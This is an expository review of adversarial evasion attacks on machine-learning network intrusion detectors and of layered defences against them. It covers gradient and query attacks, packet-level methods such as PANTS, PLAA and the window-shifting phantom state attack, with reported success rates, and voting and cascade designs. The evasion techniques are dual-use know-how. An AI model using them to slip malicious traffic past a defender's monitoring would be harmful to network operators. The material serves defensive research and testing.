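# Layered defences for learned intrusion detection under adversarial attack, and how their robustness is tested

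## Learned intrusion detectors and how they are evaded

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, while many newer ones learn from data to distinguish benign from malicious traffic. Learned detectors are vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters malicious traffic, sometimes only slightly, until the detector classifies it as benign.

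Proposed remedies include training the detector on altered traffic as well as ordinary traffic (adversarial training), having several models vote, and screening inputs for signs of tampering. A layered defence combines two or more of these mechanisms in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Each "layer" is a defence mechanism, not a layer of a neural network. It is hard to tell from published numbers how much protection the combination gives, and the reasons begin with how the detectors work and how researchers attack them.

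### From packets to an alert

Data crosses a network in packets, small units whose headers give the addresses of the sender and receiver, the port numbers that distinguish programs on the same machine, and the protocol in use. A collector groups packets into a flow if they share these values and arrive close enough together in time. The flow summarises one network conversation as a row of numbers, including its duration, packet count and bytes sent. This row, called the feature vector, is the model's only input. Researchers call these numbers the feature space, and the real packets and timings behind them the problem space.

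Many networks already produce flow records in NetFlow, a standard format for traffic monitoring. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), this makes detectors built on NetFlow features cheaper to deploy.

Seconds and bytes are on different scales, so designers commonly rescale the features before training. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, subtracts each feature's smallest value and divides by its range, which puts every feature between 0 and 1. The classifier turns the scaled row into a score, such as the probability that the flow is malicious. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert.

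In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) contrast signature-based and anomaly-based detection. Signature-based detection looks for patterns from past attacks, so it raises few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can find new attacks, but it raises more false alarms.

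The literature often blurs a further distinction between supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors. A supervised classifier trains on flows labelled benign or malicious and learns a boundary between them. An anomaly detector in the strict sense trains on traffic without attack labels, usually normal traffic, and scores how unusual a new flow is. Alatawi introduces machine-learning detectors as anomaly-based, yet all fifteen models in the study are supervised classifiers. The difference matters to an attacker, who can evade a classifier by crossing its boundary at any point but must make a flow resemble ordinary traffic to evade an anomaly detector.

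### What the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the data or the model during training. Evasion depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes three levels of knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between and may know, for example, which features the model uses. White-box access is a very strong assumption, which NIST justifies because it tests a system against the worst case.

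Black-box attackers also differ in how much of the model's output they can see. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes score-based access, where the attacker sees the model's probabilities, from decision-based access, where the attacker sees only the final label. An intruder on a real network may see neither, because a NIDS sends its alerts to the defender.

A transfer attack does not need answers from the target. The attacker trains a surrogate model, uses full knowledge of it to compute the alterations, and then tries the altered inputs on the target. This can work because classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered input, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

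Alatawi uses this set-up with a feed-forward neural network as the surrogate, then tests the altered flows on the other detectors, which include decision trees, linear models and boosted ensembles. The study describes this as a black-box transfer evaluation, but the surrogate is one of the fifteen detectors and was trained on the same data as the rest. The simulated attacker therefore has the defender's data and features, which makes the attack gray-box on NIST's scale.

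### How attacks compute the change

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a model err. It has to stay close to the original, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace the malicious flow with a benign one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three distances commonly used to measure this closeness. L0 is the number of features that change. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance the attacker may use.

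These measures come from work on images, where they approximate how noticeable a change is to a person. People don't inspect flow records that way, so the more important requirement for network traffic is that real packets could produce the altered record and still carry out the attack. No limit on distance in feature space guarantees this.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step:

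x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its true label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

A hypothetical detector uses three scaled features (duration, packet count and bytes sent) to compute z = −2·(duration) + 3·(packets) + 2·(bytes) − 2.2. A logistic function converts z into a probability of malice, and the detector raises an alert when z is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above one half. A malicious flow with the values (0.20, 0.70, 0.60) gives z = 0.70 and a probability of 0.67, so the detector flags it.

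For this flow, the gradient of the loss is about (0.66, −1.00, −0.66), with signs (+, −, −). With ε = 0.15, FGSM lengthens the duration and lowers the other two values, which gives (0.35, 0.55, 0.45). This makes z = −0.35 and the probability 0.41, so the detector classifies the flow as benign. The L∞ distance is 0.15, and the L2 distance is 0.15·√3, or about 0.26.

The size of a 0.15 change depends on how the features are scaled. If duration ranges from zero to 600 seconds, packet count from zero to 1,000 and byte count from zero to one million, the attacker must make the conversation 90 seconds longer while sending 150 fewer packets and 150,000 fewer bytes. The formula does not account for whether the attack would still work with these changes.

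For a linear model like this one, no change within the same L∞ budget does more damage than the FGSM step. The step moved z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15 × 7 = 1.05. Every further feature with a nonzero weight adds to that sum, so many small changes can amount to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect on a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

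In a model with a curved boundary the gradient changes along the way, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget this amounts to clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. Testers often start PGD from several random points and keep the best result. On image models Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around single inputs and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns PGD run on the gradients of the model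 under test, and a PGD example carried over from a surrogate has no such claim to being the worst case.

Without access to gradients an attacker can estimate them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, short for zeroth order optimization, nudge one feature up and down by a tiny amount h and compare the two values of an attack loss f, which they compute from the model's scores:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

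The vector eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so ĝᵢ estimates the gradient for feature i alone. Estimating the full gradient takes two queries per feature. For a large image this took 536,406 queries, which is why the method updates a few randomly chosen features at a time. A flow record with 40 features would need only 80, so the number of queries is a much weaker obstacle for flow records than for images.

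The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the model. HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues' 2019 paper, needs only the model's output labels. It finds a point on the decision boundary, uses the labels of random nearby points to estimate the boundary's direction, and moves along it towards the original input. JSMA, which changes the few features with the most influence on the output, and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary, also recur in the NIDS literature.

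Alatawi runs all of these, with CW in an L2 and an L∞ version, for a total of eight attacks. All eight compute their changes on the surrogate, so the test never probes the real target with ZOO or HopSkipJump, even though these two query attacks are designed for that.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, with this result:

| | Flagged as malicious | Accepted as benign |
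|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| Benign flows | 18 (false positives, FP) | 882 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows | 0.97 |
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.83 |
| F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) | 0.87 |
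| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 0.94 |

Accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when most traffic is benign. A detector that never raises an alert would have an accuracy of 0.90 on these flows, but a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Many papers also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which is 0.92 for the detector evaluated here.

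The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered malicious inputs that the whole system accepts as benign. It depends on which inputs the tester chooses to alter. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 malicious flows when they are unaltered. If the tester alters all 100 and 40 get through, the ASR is 0.40. If the tester alters only the 90 that the detector caught and 30 get through, the ASR is 0.33 for the same defence and the same attack. The ASR also means little without the FPR, since a system that flags everything has an ASR of zero.

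A composite score can hide a high attack success rate (ASR), which is the most important measure. Alatawi proposes a Robustness Index, the mean of balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and 1 − ASR. The fifteen undefended models average 0.68 on this index, which looks passable on a scale from 0 to 1, but their average ASR is 0.56, so more than half of the altered attacks get through.

### The common benchmarks

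Few researchers can publish traffic from a working network, so most results rest on a small group of public datasets:

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the data for a 1999 competition, which came from a simulated military network. Its attacks and its background traffic are those of the 1990s.
- UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, mixes normal activity with synthetic attacks from a commercial traffic generator.
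- CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, records a working week on a test network, with attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and port scans on a schedule.
- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats that approach on a larger network of rented cloud machines.
- NF-UQ-NIDS merges several earlier datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 among them, after converting them to NetFlow features. Alatawi counts 11,994,893 records in it, 77% of them benign, with twenty categories of attack.

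Each older dataset has its own features, which makes it close to impossible to compare a detector's results across them, according to *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021). The merged set addresses this problem by using a common format. However, *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) reports that the NetFlow versions work about as well as the originals for separating attacks from benign traffic, but that two of the four work poorly for telling one kind of attack from another. NF-UQ-NIDS also can't independently confirm a result on UNSW-NB15, since it contains the same traffic. Several of these datasets have errors in their labels or features, which can distort a robustness test before any attack begins.

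### Robustness depends on the attacks in the test

Researchers judge a layered defence's robustness by the attacks they have tried on it. An older case from image recognition shows how misleading this can be. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded against the same defence on 100% of the images they tried. They point out that a successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, but if the attacks are weak and mostly fail, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

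The same thing occurs within a single intrusion-detection study. In Alatawi's results, ensembles of ordinarily trained models accept 98% of the flows altered with PGD but only 9% of those altered with the L∞ version of CW. Adversarially trained models reverse the order, accepting 5% of the PGD flows and 39% of the CW flows. Testing with PGD alone would therefore make the ensemble look worthless and adversarial training look like a success, while testing with CW alone would favour the ensemble.

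An ensemble of adversarially trained decision trees combines the two mechanisms and reduces the ASR to zero for seven of the eight attacks and to 0.27 for ZOO, an average of 0.03. However, the ensemble had trained on examples from these same eight attacks, computed on the same surrogate. A second model in the system can name the attack behind an altered flow with 97% accuracy, so the attacks evidently leave traces that a model can learn, and much of the gain may come from recognising them. Alatawi accordingly limits the claim to the attacks and the transfer setting of the study. None of the eight attacks targeted the ensemble itself, and an attacker who knew how it worked would have reason to avoid leaving the traces it had learned.

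## What an attacker can change in real network traffic

Feature-space attacks such as FGSM edit the flow record directly, but an attacker on a network can change only the packets from which the record is computed. The edited record may therefore not match any real traffic.

Three constraints limit how an attacker can change real traffic. Features depend on one another because the collector computes them from the same packets. Mean packet size, for instance, is always total bytes divided by packet count. Protocols also rule out some values and sequences. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) points out that a valid TCP connection never acknowledges a packet before the other side has sent it. Finally, the altered traffic must still carry out the attack, so a password-guessing run can't leave out its guesses.

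### One flow, altered in two ways

Take the hypothetical detector that uses duration, packet count and bytes sent, and suppose it also uses mean packet size (on a scale from 0 to 1,500 bytes) and packets per second (from 0 to 10). It computes

z = −2·(duration) + 3·(packets) + 2·(bytes) − (mean size) + (rate) − 2.2

from the scaled values and raises an alert when z is above 0. The malicious flow sends 700 packets with 600,000 bytes in 120 seconds.

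| | Original flow | After FGSM, ε = 0.15 | After delaying the packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 120 s | 210 s | 300 s |
| Packets | 700 | 550 | 700 |
| Bytes | 600,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| Mean packet size | 857 bytes | 1,082 bytes | 857 bytes |
| Packets per second | 5.83 | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| z | 0.71 | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Decision | malicious | benign | benign |

FGSM changes each feature independently, and the resulting values are inconsistent. In this record, 550 packets carry 450,000 bytes, so their mean size should be 818 bytes, not 1,082. They take 210 seconds, so the rate should be 2.62 packets per second, not 4.33. No real traffic could have all five values, but the detector accepts the record because it only computes a weighted sum.

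In the last column, the attacker sends the same 700 packets but waits longer between them. This raises the duration by 0.30 and lowers the rate by 0.35 on the detector's scales, so both changes exceed the budget of 0.15. Whether the attacker can tolerate the delay depends on the attack. Password guessing still works at 40% of its original speed, but a flood slowed that much may no longer overwhelm its target.

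Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how often feature-space attacks produce contradictions of this kind. They trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15 and attacked the 4,788 denial-of-service flows that it detected. They then checked eight relations among the features, for example that two fields holding the same byte total agree, or that the mean packet length lies between the minimum and the maximum. Every unaltered record passed. With a budget of 0.1, the evasions came out as follows:

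| Features altered | Attack | Successful evasions | Evasions that break a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 | 58 (2%) |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 | 1,618 (56%) |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 | 3,422 (99%) |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 | 3,894 (over 99.9%) |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 | 2,867 (99%) |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 | 3,865 (99.8%) |

The low figures for timing partly reflect the choice of checks. Seven of the eight relations concern bytes or packet lengths. The only one that involves timing requires a flow without reply packets to have zeros in its reply fields. A record would therefore pass even if its average gap between packets exceeded its longest gap. A broken relation also doesn't prove that the flow could not have evaded detection, since a different record that is possible in real traffic might also have evaded the detector.

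Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and recomputed the features from them. None of those records broke a relation between features, as one would expect, because a total and a mean computed from the same packets are always consistent.

### The constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the gap between records and real objects a formal description. Their own experiments concern Android malware, but the framework applies to network traffic as well. A function φ turns a real object p, here a sequence of packets, into a feature vector x = φ(p). In general nobody can run φ backwards. Many packet sequences share the same record, and some records correspond to no packets at all. An attacker who has computed a promising record therefore still has to search for traffic that comes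 close to it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and they name four constraints on the search:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker is able to make. A sender can delay, pad or add packets of its own, but it usually can't rewrite the replies.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a suite of tests that both versions must pass, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.
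- Plausibility means that the altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that ordinary steps ahead of the model don't undo the change. For an Android app, such a step might remove unused code. On a network, it might discard malformed packets.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. If T is the real transformation and δ the change the attacker wanted in the features, the outcome is

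φ(T(p)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, the extra changes that come with a valid transformation. An attacker in the worked example might want a larger mean packet size, which lowers z, and so pad each of the 700 packets with 100 bytes. The mean rises from 857 to 957 bytes and lowers z by 0.07. But the total also grows by 70,000 bytes, which raises z by 0.14, so the padding makes detection more likely. Side effects can also help the attacker. They follow no particular direction of the gradient, and where φ is complicated nobody can work them out in advance.

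Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists that respects the limits real objects impose on features. The converse requires the attacker to know, for every permitted change in the features, a valid transformation that produces exactly that change. Images nearly meet this condition, since an attacker can set each pixel separately, but flow records don't, because the mean packet size can't change unless the bytes or the packet count change too.

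A successful feature-space attack doesn't establish that a real one exists. A failed search would rule out a real attack only if it checked every change the attacker can make to the features, and a box of width ε around the original record may not include them all. Constraints on what an attacker can change don't guarantee safety either. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a leading Android malware classifier and a hardened version of it by adding slices of code from harmless apps to malware, without removing anything, in a few minutes per app.

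### Attacks that start from packets

In 2021, Han and colleagues published one of the earlier attacks on intrusion detectors that alter the traffic itself. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), the attack changes the gaps between malicious packets and inserts extra packets whose size and protocol layer the attacker tunes. It searches for effective changes using a generative model and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The attacker needs to know how the defender extracts features but not which model uses them.

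Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, trained a neural network to generate evasive flows whose features obey rules about realistic network behaviour. Against two neural-network detectors, the attack succeeded on average 99% of the time with full knowledge of the target, 85% in a black-box setting and 70% in a more restricted one. Constraining features is a weaker guarantee of realism than producing actual packets, because a record can satisfy every specified rule and still break one that was left out.

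Jin and Apostolaki's PANTS starts from a packet sequence. It combines a standard attack, such as PGD or ZOO, with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The standard attack proposes a change that would mislead the classifier. The solver then looks for packets that come close to the proposed change and meet three sets of conditions: how the features follow from the packets, what the attacker can do, and what the traffic must preserve. If the solver can't find such packets, PANTS drops parts of the proposed change and keeps those that most mislead the classifier.

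Across three traffic classifiers, each built with several kinds of model, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%. Jin and Apostolaki report that this is 70% higher than one earlier method and twice the rate of another. When the task was to tell real-time applications such as games from other traffic, the rate was 81% against a simple feed-forward network and 99.8% against a transformer. On Princeton's AI blog, Jin and Apostolaki give 70.33% as the vulnerability of research-grade classifiers. None of these figures refers to intrusion detection alone. PANTS also has white-box access, which an operator testing its own system is more likely to have than an intruder. The solver guarantees that the packets meet the stated conditions, but the traffic may no longer serve its purpose if those conditions are incomplete or wrong.

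*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a malicious flow one packet at a time. For each packet, a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, chooses how much to pad the header and payload, how long to wait and which protocol flags to add. The method recomputes the flow's features after every step. The agent gains reward as the detector's output moves towards "benign" and loses reward as the traffic rate and packet sizes drift from the original. Across five types of attack and six detectors, an average of 92.78% of the flows that had been detected before modification evaded detection afterwards. The lowest rate for any combination of attack and detector was 87.4%.

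This approach avoids contradictory features, but it leaves two gaps. You and colleagues measured whether the attacks kept their character by comparing the altered traffic with the original, and they did not run the attacks against a live target. The comparison shows large changes. The traffic rate of evasive slow denial-of-service flows differed from the original by 33% to 63% on average, depending on the detector, and for password guessing the difference reached 76%. Padding raises the rate of a slow attack, which depends on staying slow. The agent also learns from the detector's classification probabilities, which an outsider rarely sees. (The abstract lists CIC-DDoS2019 as the third dataset, while the experiments use NSL-KDD.)

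### Moving packets across a window boundary

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi introduced the phantom state attack, which needs neither the detector's output nor a surrogate model. Many monitoring systems cut traffic into fixed time windows and compute features for each one. The attack shifts some of the malicious packets in time just far enough to cross a window boundary, plus a small random amount, so that they count towards a different window. It doesn't change packet contents or order, and it never shifts a packet by more than the typical variation in the gaps between that flow's packets.

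Ennaji and colleagues tested it on two sets of industrial network traffic, ToN-IoT and DataSense. Their detectors used five features for each two-second window: packet count, bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. With a maximum shift of one second, the attack success rate varied enormously:

| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
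| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The DataSense denial-of-service traffic consists of slow, sparse connections that span many windows, which gives the attack many boundaries to use. Sparse traffic also inflates the success rate. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, that window yields no record and is counted as an evasion, even though the detector may still flag the packets in a neighbouring window. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a second success rate restricted to windows that still yield a record, but their main table gives one rate per detector and doesn't separate evasions in those windows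 from emptied windows.

Defenders can also look for the shifts in packet timing. In tests on the ToN-IoT backdoor traffic, a detector that compares expected with observed packet times missed 92% of the attacked traffic when the maximum shift was 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when it was one second. The attacker therefore has to accept a less effective attack to stay hidden. A rival attack had a higher success rate on the same traffic, but it had to query the detector 29,120 times.

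### Is evasion practical?

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that research on evasion assumes far more than attackers can do. They ask whether a real intruder could meet each prerequisite of an attack. Outsiders can't edit feature vectors, and they don't receive the detector's scores or decisions, which rules out most attacks that depend on queries. An attacker must also find packets whose effect survives feature extraction and the scaling that follows. Random changes to traffic avoid these obstacles but give inconsistent results. A transfer attack avoids the queries but requires a surrogate trained on data like the defender's.

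Operators retrain their detectors as traffic patterns drift, so an attack computed against last month's model may fail against this month's. In their newest work, elShehaby and Matrawy report that periodic retraining on recent data can reduce the effectiveness of gradient-based attacks, even without any adversarial examples in the training data.

There is a strong case that feature-space attacks by outsiders are unrealistic, and part of it comes from people who build attacks. *DeepRed* (2025), which presents methods for testing learned detectors as an attacker would, faults earlier studies for relying on unrealistic threat models. But not every attack has the same prerequisites. The phantom state attack needs no feature vector, queries or model of the target. The attacker only has to control when their own packets leave and roughly guess the window length, which is easier because common extraction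 tools use only a few window sizes.

The retraining result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The experiments used gradient-based attacks, which elShehaby and Matrawy themselves consider among the hardest to mount against a real network. Retraining helps when an attack depends on details of one trained model. Shifting traffic across a window boundary targets the feature extraction that comes before the model, and Ennaji and colleagues argue that retraining the classifier alone may not remove that weakness.

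Still, the traffic-level results are not a full rebuttal. PANTS assumes full knowledge of the target and PLAA needs feedback from it, so neither contradicts the claim that outsiders lack such access. The phantom state attack needs neither, but it barely affects several kinds of malicious traffic. All three evaluations used recorded or simulated traffic, so they don't show how often an intruder would succeed on a live network. Part of the disagreement is about what a test is for, since a detector that is hard for most intruders to evade can still fail against the few who have inside knowledge. elShehaby and Matrawy ask what an outsider is likely to manage, whereas Jin and Apostolaki want operators to prepare for an attacker who knows the whole system.

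### Relying on features that are hard to change

elShehaby and Matrawy have also proposed a defence that takes traffic-level attacks seriously. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024), elShehaby and Matrawy rate each feature from 0 to 1 by how freely an attacker could change it through real packets. The defender then drops the features with high scores or replaces them with neutral values. The longest gap between packets from the client scores high, since the client only has to wait. The destination address scores zero, because changing it would send the attack to the wrong machine.

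The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. One component is zero for protocol identifiers, addresses, port numbers and other fields that the connection needs in order to function. Another depends on how many values the feature can take. It is 0.5 for a feature with two values and rises in a straight line to 1 at 255 values. A third falls with the number of correlated features, c:

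0.5 + 0.5 / 2ᶜ

Correlated features score lower because an attacker may be unable to move them in opposite directions. elShehaby and Matrawy keep this penalty small because some attacks change traffic blindly, without following a gradient. With three correlated features the component is 0.56, and if the other four components are 1, the total score is still 0.89. Even a two-valued feature with many correlates would score 0.76 if the other three components were 1. The components for correlation and number of possible values therefore only adjust the ranking, whereas a zero in another component makes the total score zero.

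elShehaby and Matrawy tested the defence on three public datasets with several models, using both feature-space and traffic-level attacks. They report that it greatly reduces vulnerability and that detection remains solid. There is a plausible mechanism for the gain, because an attacker can't exploit a feature that the model no longer reads. The defence also doesn't depend on predicting which attack will come.

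It is harder to judge from benchmark accuracy how much detection suffers when the timing and size features are dropped. Without them, a model depends more on fields such as addresses and ports. On a test network where scripted attacks go to fixed machines, those fields can identify the attack, so a detector might lose little accuracy there and much more on a network with different machines. Some detectors would also have no safe features left. In the phantom state experiments, for example, all five features depend on when the sender's packets arrive.

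The scores also rest on the assumption that the attacker controls only one end of the conversation. elShehaby and Matrawy treat features of the server's replies as very hard to alter, which is reasonable when the server is the victim. But when malware on an infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, the attacker can shape the replies and choose the port, so the same features would need much higher scores.

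### Why a distance limit is a poor guide

A feature-space test without traffic constraints counts impossible records as evasions, so it underestimates a detector's robustness and can greatly overestimate the benefit of a defence. Suppose an operator put Espindola and colleagues' eight checks in front of their classifier and rejected every record that failed one. In a feature-space test, the checks would stop 3,894 of the 3,895 evasions that PGD achieved on volume features and cut the attack success rate from 81% to 0.02%. Yet every record that Espindola and colleagues recomputed from altered packets would pass, so the checks would do nothing against an attacker who changes real traffic. This example doesn't show whether training on impossible records gives any protection against possible ones.

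A distance limit can also hide real weaknesses. In the worked example, an attacker who only delays packets and keeps every feature within 0.15 of its original value can stretch the flow to about 162 seconds, which gives z = 0.42 and still triggers an alert. Stretching the flow to 300 seconds evades the detector, so a tester who stopped at the limit would wrongly conclude that delays don't work.

elShehaby and Matrawy point out in their 2024 paper that an attacker can change traffic features by a large amount as long as the attack still works. Jin and Apostolaki note that sending just one dummy packet after a short gap can easily push a flow outside the region in which an existing certification method guarantees the classifier's decision.

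Raising the budget ε from 0.15 to 0.35 would bring the 300-second flow within the limit, but it would also allow many more records that no traffic could produce.

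## How layers are combined and what they can add

A layered defence needs a rule that combines the outputs of its layers into one decision. The same three detectors can miss under 1% of attacks or nearly half of them, depending on the rule.

### Voting rules

Under the any-layer rule, the system flags a flow if at least one layer flags it. The all-layer rule requires every layer to flag it, and the majority rule requires more than half to do so. Suppose that each of three layers misses 20% of attacks and flags 5% of benign flows, and that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one layer doesn't make an error by another more or less likely.

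The any-layer rule misses an attack only when all three layers miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. But a benign flow gets through without an alert only when all three layers accept it. That probability is 0.95³ = 0.857, so the system flags 14.3% of benign traffic. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Rule | Attacks missed | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
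| One layer alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Each added layer raises the false-alarm rate under the any-layer rule. Five such layers would flag 22.6% of benign flows and ten would flag 40.1%. To hold the total at 5% with three layers, the designer would have to tune each one to flag no more than 1.7%, and each would then miss more attacks. Comparing the 0.8% miss rate with a single layer's 20% is therefore misleading. A fair comparison would loosen the single detector's threshold until it also flagged 14.3% of benign flows, and then count the attacks it still missed.

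For two layers, the share of flows that at least one layer flags (the any-layer rule) plus the share that both flag (the all-layer rule) equals the sum of the two layers' individual shares. The any-layer rule's detection rate is therefore above the pair's average by exactly as much as the all-layer rule's is below it. The same holds for false-alarm rates, and neither result requires the layers to be independent.

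Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured both rules on real products. Nine configurations of four detectors inspected the same SQL injection attacks (attempts to insert database commands through a web application's inputs) and the same harmless requests. Across all 36 pairs of configurations, the any-layer rule detected about 60% more attacks than the individual detectors, in relative terms, and lowered the share of harmless requests left alone by about 10%. The all-layer rule detected fewer attacks but left more harmless requests alone.

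Pairs that combined different kinds of tool did best. On one web application, a database traffic monitor detected 12% of the attacks and a network detector with custom rules detected 59%. Neither raised a false alarm, and together they detected considerably more than either did alone. But the test included only 45 harmless requests, and a detector that flags 5% of such requests would still have about a 10% chance of flagging none of them. The test also didn't include attacks altered to evade these detectors.

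### Passing a flow from one stage to the next

A cascade runs its layers in sequence, and not every flow goes through all of them. If a later stage rechecks only the alarms, the cascade follows the all-layer rule. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration testing with language models, explains that if the stages' errors are independent, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Two such stages that each detect 80% of attacks and flag 5% of benign flows would together detect 64% of attacks and flag 0.25% of benign flows. If the later stage instead rechecks only the flows that the earlier one accepted, the cascade follows the any-layer rule, and the same two stages would detect 96% of attacks and flag 9.75% of benign flows.

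Many cascades pass a flow on only when the early stage is unsure. *Dynamically Sacrificing Accuracy for Reduced Computation* (2018) describes the general procedure for neural networks. Each model returns an answer and a confidence score, and the procedure stops at the first model whose score reaches its threshold. If none does, the last model's answer is used. This is meant to save computation, since easy inputs never reach the later models.

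The same idea appears in intrusion detection. *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (2026) describes a baseline version in which a boosted-tree classifier decides alone if its confidence is at least 85% and otherwise passes the event to a language model. In *VPID* (2026), a decision tree sets aside sessions that match obvious patterns of normal traffic, and a second classifier examines the rest. Lowering the tree's threshold sends more of the ambiguous sessions to the second classifier, which improves detection but requires more computation.

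The weakness of this design is that later stages cannot correct the first stage's confident mistakes. For example, the first stage might confidently flag 70 of 100 attacks, confidently accept 10 as benign and pass on the other 20. If the second stage catches 16 of those 20, the system misses 14 attacks. Even with a perfect second stage, it would miss the 10 that the first stage accepted. An attacker who can make the first stage confidently classify a flow as benign can therefore evade the whole system, however many stages follow.

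### Routing each flow to one model

Some systems keep a pool of classifiers and choose one for each flow. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, sometimes trying a new machine and sometimes returning to the best one so far.

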